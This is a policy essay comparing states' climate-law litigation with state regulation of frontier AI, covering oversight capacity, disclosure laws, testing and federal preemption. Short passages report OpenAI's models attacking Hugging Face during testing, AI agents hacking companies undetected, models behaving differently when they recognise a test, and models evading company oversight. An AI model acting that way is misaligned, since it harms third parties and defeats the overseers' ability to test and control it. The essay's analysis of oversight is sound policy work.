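Most of the majority opinion is about standing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's First Climate Change Decision*. The federal government argued that climate change harms everyone and that new American cars cause only a small part of it. Justice John Paul Stevens answered that rising seas were already covering land Massachusetts owned, that American vehicles contributed meaningfully to climate change, and that federal limits would slow the damage even if they could not stop it.

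Stevens also thought a state deserved special consideration. Massachusetts cannot negotiate a climate treaty with China, and federal law restricts its power to set its own car standards. The Supreme Court (2007) reasoned that, in exchange, Congress had ordered the EPA to protect the state and had given the state a right to challenge the agency's rejection of a petition.

The Court then held that the act's definition of an air pollutant covers greenhouse gases. The EPA therefore had to decide whether the gases endanger people, or explain why the science was too uncertain to decide. It could not cite its preference for other policies as a reason to refuse. But the Court did not order the agency to set limits, or even to find that greenhouse gases were dangerous.

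The Bush administration never made the decision. In December 2007 EPA officials emailed a draft finding to White House staff, who declined to open it. Barack Obama's EPA issued the endangerment finding in December 2009, and the first federal greenhouse gas standards for cars followed in 2010, as part of the national car deal.

| Step | Date | Time since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Petition to the EPA | October 1999 | |
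| EPA's refusal | September 2003 | Nearly 4 years |
| Supreme Court judgment | April 2007 | 7½ years |
| Endangerment finding | December 2009 | 10 years |
| Vehicle standards published | May 2010 | 10½ years |

Most of that time passed before the judgment. But after they won, the states still waited three years for a binding rule, which came only after a president who agreed with them took office.

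### Challenges to deregulation in Trump's first term

From 2017, states went to court mainly to stop agencies from weakening existing rules. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University School of Law, counted such cases. According to the method note reproduced in its *Trump Executive Actions Tracker*, the count covered regulations, guidance and agency memoranda, but not lawsuits over executive orders or individual projects. It combined different courts' rulings on the same action into one entry.

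By December 2020 the Trump administration had won 28 of 165 challenges, or 17 percent, Taylor (2020) reported. In the other 137, a court ruled against the agency or the agency withdrew its policy after being sued. The administration won 19 percent of the 102 challenges about the environment, energy and natural resources. Agencies normally win far more often, averaging 69 percent across eleven studies, according to Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*.

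Federal law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain its final decision. To repeal a rule, the agency must follow the same steps and also address the evidence it once used to justify the rule. An analysis in Bloomberg Law found that, in the cases that ended in a written decision, agencies lost 78 times for failing to give a reasoned explanation and 26 times for failing to take comments properly.

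Agencies also misread their statutes. In January 2021, on the last full day of Trump's term, the appeals court in Washington struck down his weaker rule for power plants because the EPA had misunderstood what the Clean Air Act let it require. Davis Noll, in *Tired of Winning*, considered whether the judges' politics could explain the losses and found the argument lacking. (Davis Noll was the institute's litigation director, and the institute had filed briefs in several of the cases.)

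The 17 percent figure includes challenges by companies and advocacy groups, so it isn't a record of the states alone. It also reflects opponents' choice to sue over the rules they think they can beat. In a comparison across presidents, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) found that most major rules are never challenged and that presidents' win rates have generally fallen since the Clinton administration, so 69 percent was probably too high a benchmark for 2020.

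The administration also had successes. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* notes that a rollback of methane limits for oil and gas went ahead despite a lawsuit, as did a narrower reading of the Clean Water Act in all states but one. Using its own count, the Interior Department claimed to have won 80 percent of its cases. Still, the gap between 17 and 69 percent is hard to explain by counting methods alone.

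### What a court victory achieves

When a court strikes down a repeal, the old rule usually comes back into force. If no old rule was in force before the repeal, the states may gain very little from winning, as happened with power plants. The Supreme Court suspended Obama's limits on existing plants in 2016, and in 2022 it ruled that the limits went beyond the EPA's authority. The Biden EPA issued new limits in 2024, with the first deadlines for existing coal plants in 2030.

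The EPA repealed the 2024 limits for existing coal plants in September 2026, along with the carbon capture requirements for some new gas plants. States and cities sued on October 1, and the court had not ruled by early November (Jones 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*). After more than ten years of rules and lawsuits, no existing power plant has had to meet a federal carbon limit.

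An agency that loses can also write another version of the rule, and its opponents then have to start again. Davis Noll and Pries call this "regulatory whack-a-mole."

But delay can be very valuable to states when a president has only four years. If a court takes two years to reject a badly explained repeal, the agency may not have time to finish a better one. Delay can also favor the administration. No court ruled on Trump's 2020 relaxation of the car standards before he left office, so carmakers sold cars under the weaker rules until the Biden EPA replaced them.

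Early in its second term, the administration also lost most district court rulings. It lost 26 of 27 in May 2025, according to Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025), and about two-thirds to three-quarters before that. Those figures cover every subject, including immigration and federal jobs, but only the lowest federal courts. The Supreme Court later lifted or narrowed several such orders.

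### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The EPA published its repeal of the 2009 endangerment finding on February 18, 2026. It argues mainly that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate car emissions for their effect on the global climate. It also argues that limiting these emissions would be futile because it would affect the climate too little.

Opponents filed the first lawsuit that day in the appeals court in Washington, and dozens of others joined, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026). Menton is a blogger who supports the repeal and has followed the docket closely. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. One of the motions asked it to suspend the repeal while the case goes on. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) reported that by mid-August the court had still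 not scheduled the main briefs.

On July 29 about 20 states, along with cities and environmental groups, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) quotes their reasoning. When the EPA proposed the repeal, it based the futility argument on a draft report by a small group of climate skeptics. The final rule replaced that report with a new analysis that used data and methods the public had not seen. Environmental and health groups had already sued in June over the agency's procedures (Chemnick, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, 2026). Many rollbacks in Trump's first term failed because of faults like these.

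Menton suspects that the challengers are stalling until a Democrat can take office in 2029. The procedural complaint looks serious enough to raise on its merits, but the states do have reason to fear a quick Supreme Court ruling. All five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority have left the Court, and three of the four dissenters remain. If the Court narrowed or overruled that decision, a future EPA could not restore the limits without a new act of Congress. But unless the appeals court suspends the repeal, the country will have no federal greenhouse gas limits for cars while a slow case proceeds.

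### New York's and Vermont's climate superfund laws

States have done worse when defending their own attempts to make oil companies pay for climate damage. In 2024 Vermont and then New York passed "climate superfund" laws, modeled on the federal program that charges polluters for cleaning up toxic sites. New York sought $75 billion over 25 years from companies that extracted or refined fossil fuels between 2000 and 2024 and were responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions. Each company would pay according to its share, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

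West Virginia, 21 other states and several business groups sued New York in February 2025. In April, Trump's Executive Order 14260 against state climate laws named both superfund laws, and the Justice Department sued both states in May.

The EPA's repeal then gave the two states a new argument. If the agency says the Clean Air Act gives it no power over greenhouse gases from cars, it seems odd to say the same act stops states from dealing with those gases. *How Trump's EPA rollbacks give US states new tools in climate suits* (Noor, 2026) reports that environmental groups made this point in defense of Vermont's law. Senators Whitehouse and Gillibrand argued in a brief supporting New York that Congress had never shown a clear purpose to preempt such laws.

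On August 31, 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes of the federal trial court in northern New York ruled against the state. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) explains that she relied mainly on a 2021 appeals court decision rejecting New York City's claims against oil companies. The appeals court had held that federal law governs pollution that crosses state and national borders. Sannes saw little difference between the city's claims and the state's law, since both would charge companies for emissions worldwide. She also held that charging foreign producers would intrude on federal control of foreign affairs.

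She also rejected the argument based on the repeal. She wrote that preemption depends on the system Congress created, and that the EPA's decision about how to use it "has no impact." She cited *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), in which several states had sued power companies over their emissions. The Supreme Court held that Congress had given the EPA authority over those emissions, whether or not the agency used it. *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the states' biggest victory, had established that authority and so helped defeat a later lawsuit by states.

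On September 23, in the Justice Department's case, a second judge, P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan, declared the New York law unconstitutional and permanently barred the state from enforcing it, the law blog Gravel2Gavel reported. New York has appealed, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026).

Vermont's law was still awaiting a ruling in late September. NRDC's *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law* reports that Judge Mary Kay Lanthier has heard the arguments. The 2021 decision binds her too, so Vermont will probably have to win on appeal. At least ten other states have considered similar bills, and the New York ruling may make their legislators hesitate, as News From The States' *Judge blocks New York's 'climate Superfund' law as other states watch closely* (2026) suggests.

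These rulings leave New York without federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars or its own way to charge oil companies for climate damage. State AI laws are safer from this kind of ruling for now, because Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI that resembles the Clean Air Act.

### *Suncor v. Boulder*

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in state court in 2018, seeking money for local damage from climate change. The Colorado Supreme Court held in May 2025 that federal law did not preempt the claims, according to Colorado Lawyer's *In re County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025). The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal. In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the Court also told both sides to argue whether it had jurisdiction, since no trial had taken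 place.

At the October 5 hearing, the companies and the Trump administration argued that the Clean Air Act bars such claims. They also argued, much more broadly, that the structure of the Constitution stops a state from applying its law to global emissions. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported that argument (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). Justice Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and pointed to earlier cases that treated interstate pollution as a federal matter.

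Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, said the case was about companies deceiving the public. As an analogy, he said nobody has ever thought that only federal law can provide a remedy if somebody in California releases a computer virus that causes mass damage in Colorado. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reported that Justice Samuel Alito had recused himself, which leaves eight justices. A tie would let the case continue in Colorado without settling the question for other states. The Court usually decides cases argued in October by the following summer.

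Russell's example could easily describe an AI model that carries out a cyberattack. If the justices accepted the constitutional argument, AI developers could use it against state injury claims even though Congress has passed no AI safety law. A ruling based only on the Clean Air Act would help them little. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, told Drugmand that the companies' broadest theory "had a bad day," so a constitutional ruling, the greater danger to state AI claims, looks fairly unlikely.

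### What states could sue over in AI

In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the states enforced a duty that Congress had placed on a federal agency, but no statute orders any agency to make frontier AI safe. A state could petition the Commerce Department for safety rules, but the department could reply, probably correctly, that Congress never gave it the power to write them.

States also have no federal AI rules to defend. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he did not have to take public comments or address the evidence behind it, because a president can simply cancel a predecessor's order. His first-term agencies lost a high share of their court cases because of those requirements.

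Congress could create such a duty. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary decide whether to use its emergency power, and courts rarely review that kind of choice. If the bill said the secretary "shall" act once a model crosses a defined level of risk, and let states petition and sue, states could bring a case much like Massachusetts's. If Congress asks states to give up their own laws, they would have good reason to demand that wording. They would also want deadlines, since ten and a half years is far too long to wait for a rule on AI.

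States can already sue when the administration withholds money without permission from Congress. In 2025 the Transportation Department froze a program to build electric car chargers, and that June a federal judge in Seattle ordered it to release the money to 14 states. Congress had told the department to distribute the money by formula. The same month, a judge in Rhode Island stopped the department from requiring 20 states to help with immigration enforcement in return for transport grants. A state that lost broadband money over its AI law could cite both rulings.

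States could also sue an agency that tried to preempt their AI laws without the authority to do so. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It also barred states from adopting their own rules. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state rules, because the commission had given up the authority over internet service that it needed to impose the ban. California had passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block it.

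The net neutrality litigation is a better precedent for AI than the superfund cases. New York lost because the courts found that Congress had made the subject federal, so the EPA's retreat could not return it to the states. With net neutrality, the FCC was trying to keep states out of a field that it said it had no power to regulate. The FCC would face much the same objection if it tried to preempt SB 53 with a disclosure standard for AI models.

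Attorneys general can also act under general consumer protection law, as they have already done with OpenAI. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarizing patients' records, over allegations that it had exaggerated the tool's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about its products. In January 2026 Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over harm to children.

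People who are harmed can bring their own suits under state injury law. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward, including one that the product was defective. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on either point.

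Injury law works poorly against the catastrophes that the frontier laws address. It is slow (Boulder's case has gone eight years without a trial), and a disaster that killed thousands of people could cause more damage than the developer could pay for. The prospect of a large judgment may still make a company more careful, but only if its managers and investors think a disaster is likely enough to plan for.

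State disclosure laws could make deception cases easier to bring. A developer that publishes a safety framework makes specific statements about its conduct, which an attorney general can compare with the company's internal records. Because the FRONTIER Act leaves general state laws in place, many of these deception cases could probably still go forward under it.

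## How AI's speed, reach and technical demands strain the comparison

States could spend years on waivers and lawsuits over climate policy partly because cars and power plants change slowly, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. An AI disaster could be irreversible, software crosses borders easily, and states employ few people who can test a frontier model. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, but the shortage of expertise may matter more.

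### Forty-two months in car regulation and in AI

California asked for its first greenhouse gas waiver in December 2005, and the EPA granted it 42 months later, on June 30, 2009. AI changes a great deal in that time. The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, usually in software, that it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

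If the time horizon of the best models doubled every 3.6 months, it would double nearly 12 times during California's 42-month wait, growing about 3,250-fold. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so it would reach about 3,250 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

The calculation illustrates how much could change during such a delay, but it is not a forecast. METR's first estimate, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, which would mean six doublings, or a 64-fold increase, in 42 months. The faster rate also gives absurd results over long periods. Over the ten and a half years between the petition in *Massachusetts v. EPA* and the first federal limits on cars' greenhouse gases, there would be 35 doublings, and AI would be able to do tasks that would take one person 17 million years.

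The current rate looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put California's wait at roughly 11 to 13 doublings. The time horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A longer horizon in programming also doesn't translate directly into more danger.

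An AI company can move its customers to a new model overnight, but cars change far more slowly. Manufacturers typically redesign a car every five to eight years, and the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so most of the fleet predates a new standard for years after it takes effect. California waited 42 months for federal permission to enforce its vehicle emissions standards, but it lost only about one model year of enforcement because the standards began with model year 2009.

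However, the 42 months were spent waiting for federal permission, which state AI laws don't need. All three states enacted their frontier laws within two years of the SB 1047 veto, while Congress passed none. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Pritzker blamed special interests for Congress's inaction.

But states can take a long time to put their laws into effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about 18 months before developers have to comply with it. Illinois left a similar gap between signing its law and requiring the first audits. At METR's current rate, the time horizon would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

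California's response to this year's incidents was also quick at first and then slow. On September 18, 2026, about two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He gave officials until November 16 to advise him on four possible changes to state law:

- putting certified outside evaluators inside the largest developers' labs for regular audits
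- having evaluators verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and regular tests that it works
- making companies report more kinds of loss of control

Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years before he issued his AI executive order. Five days after the order, his office named outside experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). But the state has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying evaluators, so it may not certify any until the middle of that year.

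AI's speed is also a reason to keep any federal preemption short. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have restricted state laws on AI development for three years, long enough for ten doublings at METR's rate. Even one of Bullock's two-year windows allows more than six doublings. If Congress stops states from responding to new abilities for that long, it needs to give a federal agency the power to respond instead.

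As Bailey argued, disclosure laws are less likely to fall behind the technology than detailed conduct rules. The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 53 requires a company to update its framework at least once a year. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is more likely to become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, advised lawmakers to plan for replacing such measures as well as raising the numbers. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to pass them.

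### Late rules and irreversible harm

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so warming depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted. Suppose a rule would cut emissions by 10 million tons a year but takes effect four years late. The delay adds 40 million tons to the atmosphere, but the rule still prevents 10 million tons of emissions in every later year. States that waited for a friendlier president therefore lost only part of the benefit of their climate rules.

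After a single AI catastrophe, new laws might not be able to limit the damage as late climate policy can. An engineered pathogen, for example, would keep spreading whatever a legislature did next. Bommasani and colleagues warned of "potentially irreversible harms" from powerful AI without safeguards, but noted that experts disagree about how likely they are.

A late AI rule can still be useful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each year carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and that a safety rule would halve it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 percent without the rule and 4.9 percent with it. If the rule arrives four years late, the chance is 6.8 percent, so the late rule achieves about 60 percent of the possible reduction. A climate rule that was four years late would achieve the same share of its possible emissions savings over the decade.

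The example assumes that the danger is the same every year. Most of it might come soon after models gain a new ability, before anybody has prepared a defense, and a rule that arrived four years late would miss nearly all of it. Or the danger might keep growing as models improve, and a late rule would miss little of it as long as the rule suited the newer models. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the case for acting quickly depends on when the danger comes at least as much as on whether the harm is reversible.

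Climate change can also do permanent damage, such as wiping out a species or melting an ice sheet, but scientists can measure the warming that leads to it. With AI, there might be no clear sign that a model is dangerous until it causes a disaster.

Near misses may give AI regulators some warning. Newsom's order cites several cases of people apparently trying to make biological weapons with AI, and of AI agents hacking other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed. Officials can learn from such cases only if they hear about them, so California's finding that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack exposed a serious gap in SB 53. The fourth change in Newsom's order is meant to close that gap.

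### What local voters gain

Los Angeles drivers paid more for cleaner cars and got cleaner air. This fits the economic principle, described by Fu and Phillips-Robins, that the most local government able to manage a problem should handle it, provided its own residents feel the full effects of its actions.

AI safety rules fit that principle poorly. Many of the developers that bear the costs are in California, while the benefits go to people everywhere. Californians are about 12 percent of Americans and 0.5 percent of the world's population. Voters also can't see the main benefit, which is that a disaster doesn't happen. On this reasoning, a state looking after only its own residents would regulate frontier AI too little.

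Residents would still gain something. An AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down a state's hospitals or water systems, and it can also target local companies. Hugging Face is based in New York, so New York had a direct interest in how a San Francisco developer ran its tests. Many people are also uneasy about AI. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited.

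States have also adopted climate rules that brought them little local benefit. California's limits on carbon dioxide from cars did almost nothing for the state's own climate, and the northeastern states' caps on power plant emissions did similarly little for theirs. This is good evidence that voters will support a policy mainly for other people's sake. But California's carbon rules came from an agency that voters already trusted to fight smog, and cleaner cars usually helped with both problems. Where residents saw little besides the cost, as with the electricity charges in New Jersey and Virginia, a new governor could take the state out of the cap program.

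Voters notice data centers more readily than they notice catastrophic risk. In July 2026 Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on building large data centers (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The frontier laws don't need that kind of voter support while they cost so little. A law that put auditors in every large lab and slowed releases would cost California's most important industry much more, and its supporters would need to explain better how Californians benefit.

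### Models in other states, inside companies and abroad

An AI developer can serve users in all fifty states from one data center, but each state can still set conditions on what the developer sells to its residents, as California does with fuel.

Companies also use AI models internally before they release them, sometimes for months. A carmaker's prototypes pollute very little before the car goes on sale, but a model can do serious damage during testing, as OpenAI's did. Tailpipe standards don't deal with a comparable risk.

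States can regulate the internal use of AI models by developers with a strong connection to the state. The three frontier laws already require large developers to assess the risks of such use and send the state regular summaries. The Carnegie Endowment notes that under SB 53 these risks include a model getting around the company's oversight.

A company's own summary may not tell officials much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The outside evaluators had unusually good access and could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR's and Anthropic's researchers had that evidence and were still often unsure how to interpret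 it. A state official who gets a few pages from a company every three months will usually understand less.

Before SB 53 took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The public will learn even less, because California publishes incident reports only as anonymous yearly totals, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but Spangler reported that the state attorney general's office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September.

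States have the least control over foreign models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking ability.

SB 53 could in principle cover a large Chinese developer that did business in California, but the state would struggle to inspect it or collect a fine. If the developer released a model for download, California could regulate local companies that host it and stop state agencies from using it, but could not recall copies already downloaded. Once a downloadable model has a dangerous ability, the care American developers take with their own models protects people much less.

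Congress could not recall the copies either, so this is a weak argument for preemption. It is a better argument for international agreements, as Chinese emissions are in climate policy. Unless the emissions move elsewhere, each ton of carbon dioxide that California avoids reduces warming a little, even if China emits more. With AI, however, one careless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful.

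State rules may still be useful during the few months when only the leading American developers' models have a new ability. If a company must disclose that its latest model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals get some warning before a free model can do the same. This benefit is modest compared with a permanent cut in emissions, and it depends on the company disclosing the ability promptly and on someone using the time to fix the flaws.

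### Staff, money and laboratories

The California Air Resources Board has more than 1,500 employees, an annual budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, and its own laboratories for testing cars. The newest, in Riverside, is part of a complex that cost more than $400 million. The offices in charge of frontier AI laws are much smaller, and most of them are new.

| Office | Role | Capacity | Tests products itself |
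|---|---|---|---|
| California Air Resources Board | Writes and enforces vehicle standards | More than 1,500 staff | Yes |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Receive reports; sue for penalties | New AI oversight program in the attorney general's office | No |
| New York's AI office and attorney general | Register developers and write rules; sue for penalties | First full-time hire in September 2026; new enforcement unit in November | No |
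| Illinois attorney general | Sues for penalties | Private auditors will check companies from 2028 | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (federal) | Evaluates models under voluntary agreements | $100 million a year in a draft bill | Yes |

The air board's laboratories helped catch Volkswagen cheating. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that the company's diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. The board's engineers kept testing, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to state and federal officials that its software turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected a test. AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, and a state that relies on the developer's account would have trouble detecting this.

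New York's AI office, known as DIGIT, hired Marc Gilman as its deputy director and first full-time employee in September 2026, Spangler reported. Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company. The office planned to start registering developers in November and will publish a yearly report on frontier model safety. In November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also handle online scams, privacy and chatbots used by children.

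Other states would probably start with even fewer resources. StateScoop also describes a November survey by an association of state technology chiefs, in which 56 percent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called understaffing a major challenge. Those officials mostly oversee how state agencies use AI, so the survey is weak evidence about enforcement against developers. But a state regulating frontier models would be competing for many of the same people, and for researchers whom AI companies pay far more.

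R Street's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* doubted in 2025 that California's public bodies could carry out an AI bill on automated decisions. It described the delays to Colorado's AI law as a warning about rules that a state cannot administer. The warning applies less to SB 53, which mostly requires companies to write and submit documents. It would apply much more if California had to judge whether a kill switch worked.

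Supporters of state laws can answer that California also took decades to build up the air board. New York and Illinois charge large developers part of the cost of oversight, so their offices can grow without depending entirely on the state budget. California plans to certify outside evaluators and draw on their expertise. But the states may have only a few years to build expertise in AI comparable to the air board's in its field.

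States could save some effort by pooling what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This is practical because New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California can pass incident reports to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies, though it is less clear that this includes agencies in other states.

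### Classified information and the cryptography findings

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also small for its task. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, and Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the center was still far from matching its British counterpart. But it can work with agencies that hold secrets about weapons and foreign governments, an advantage no state could gain by spending more.

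Testing whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon requires people who know what a weapon maker would need. Much of that knowledge is classified, and few state officials have the clearance to see it. Publishing a detailed test could also help the people it is meant to stop. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that Congress, for similar reasons, gave nuclear safety to a federal agency, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant. They also warn that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck.

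The cryptography findings of December 2026 show why federal involvement matters. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the federal government first, did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

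The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secrets and breaks other countries' codes, was far better placed to respond than any state office. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to move faster to newer encryption standards days before the announcement. Washington had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid. An official in Sacramento could not have known which military systems were exposed, and sharing the details with more offices would have increased the risk of a leak.

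SB 53 probably did not require a report, because a mathematical discovery is not a theft, a loss of control or a deception by a model. A broader duty to tell the state immediately might have done more harm than good.

But neither company appears to have had a federal duty to report the discovery either. A less cautious developer could have kept quiet, or published the method to attract attention. The NSA also has mixed motives, because a weakness that endangers American networks may help it read foreign messages. States run hospitals, courts and benefit systems that depend on the same encryption, so they have good reason to want the problem fixed quickly.

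These are strong arguments for federal testing, but Congress can act on them without removing the states' disclosure rules. A federal laboratory can test a model for weapons risks while a state makes the developer publish its safety framework and protects employees who report violations. According to CSIS, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements in 2026. SB 53 was already in force, and it evidently did not deter those companies from cooperating with the federal government.
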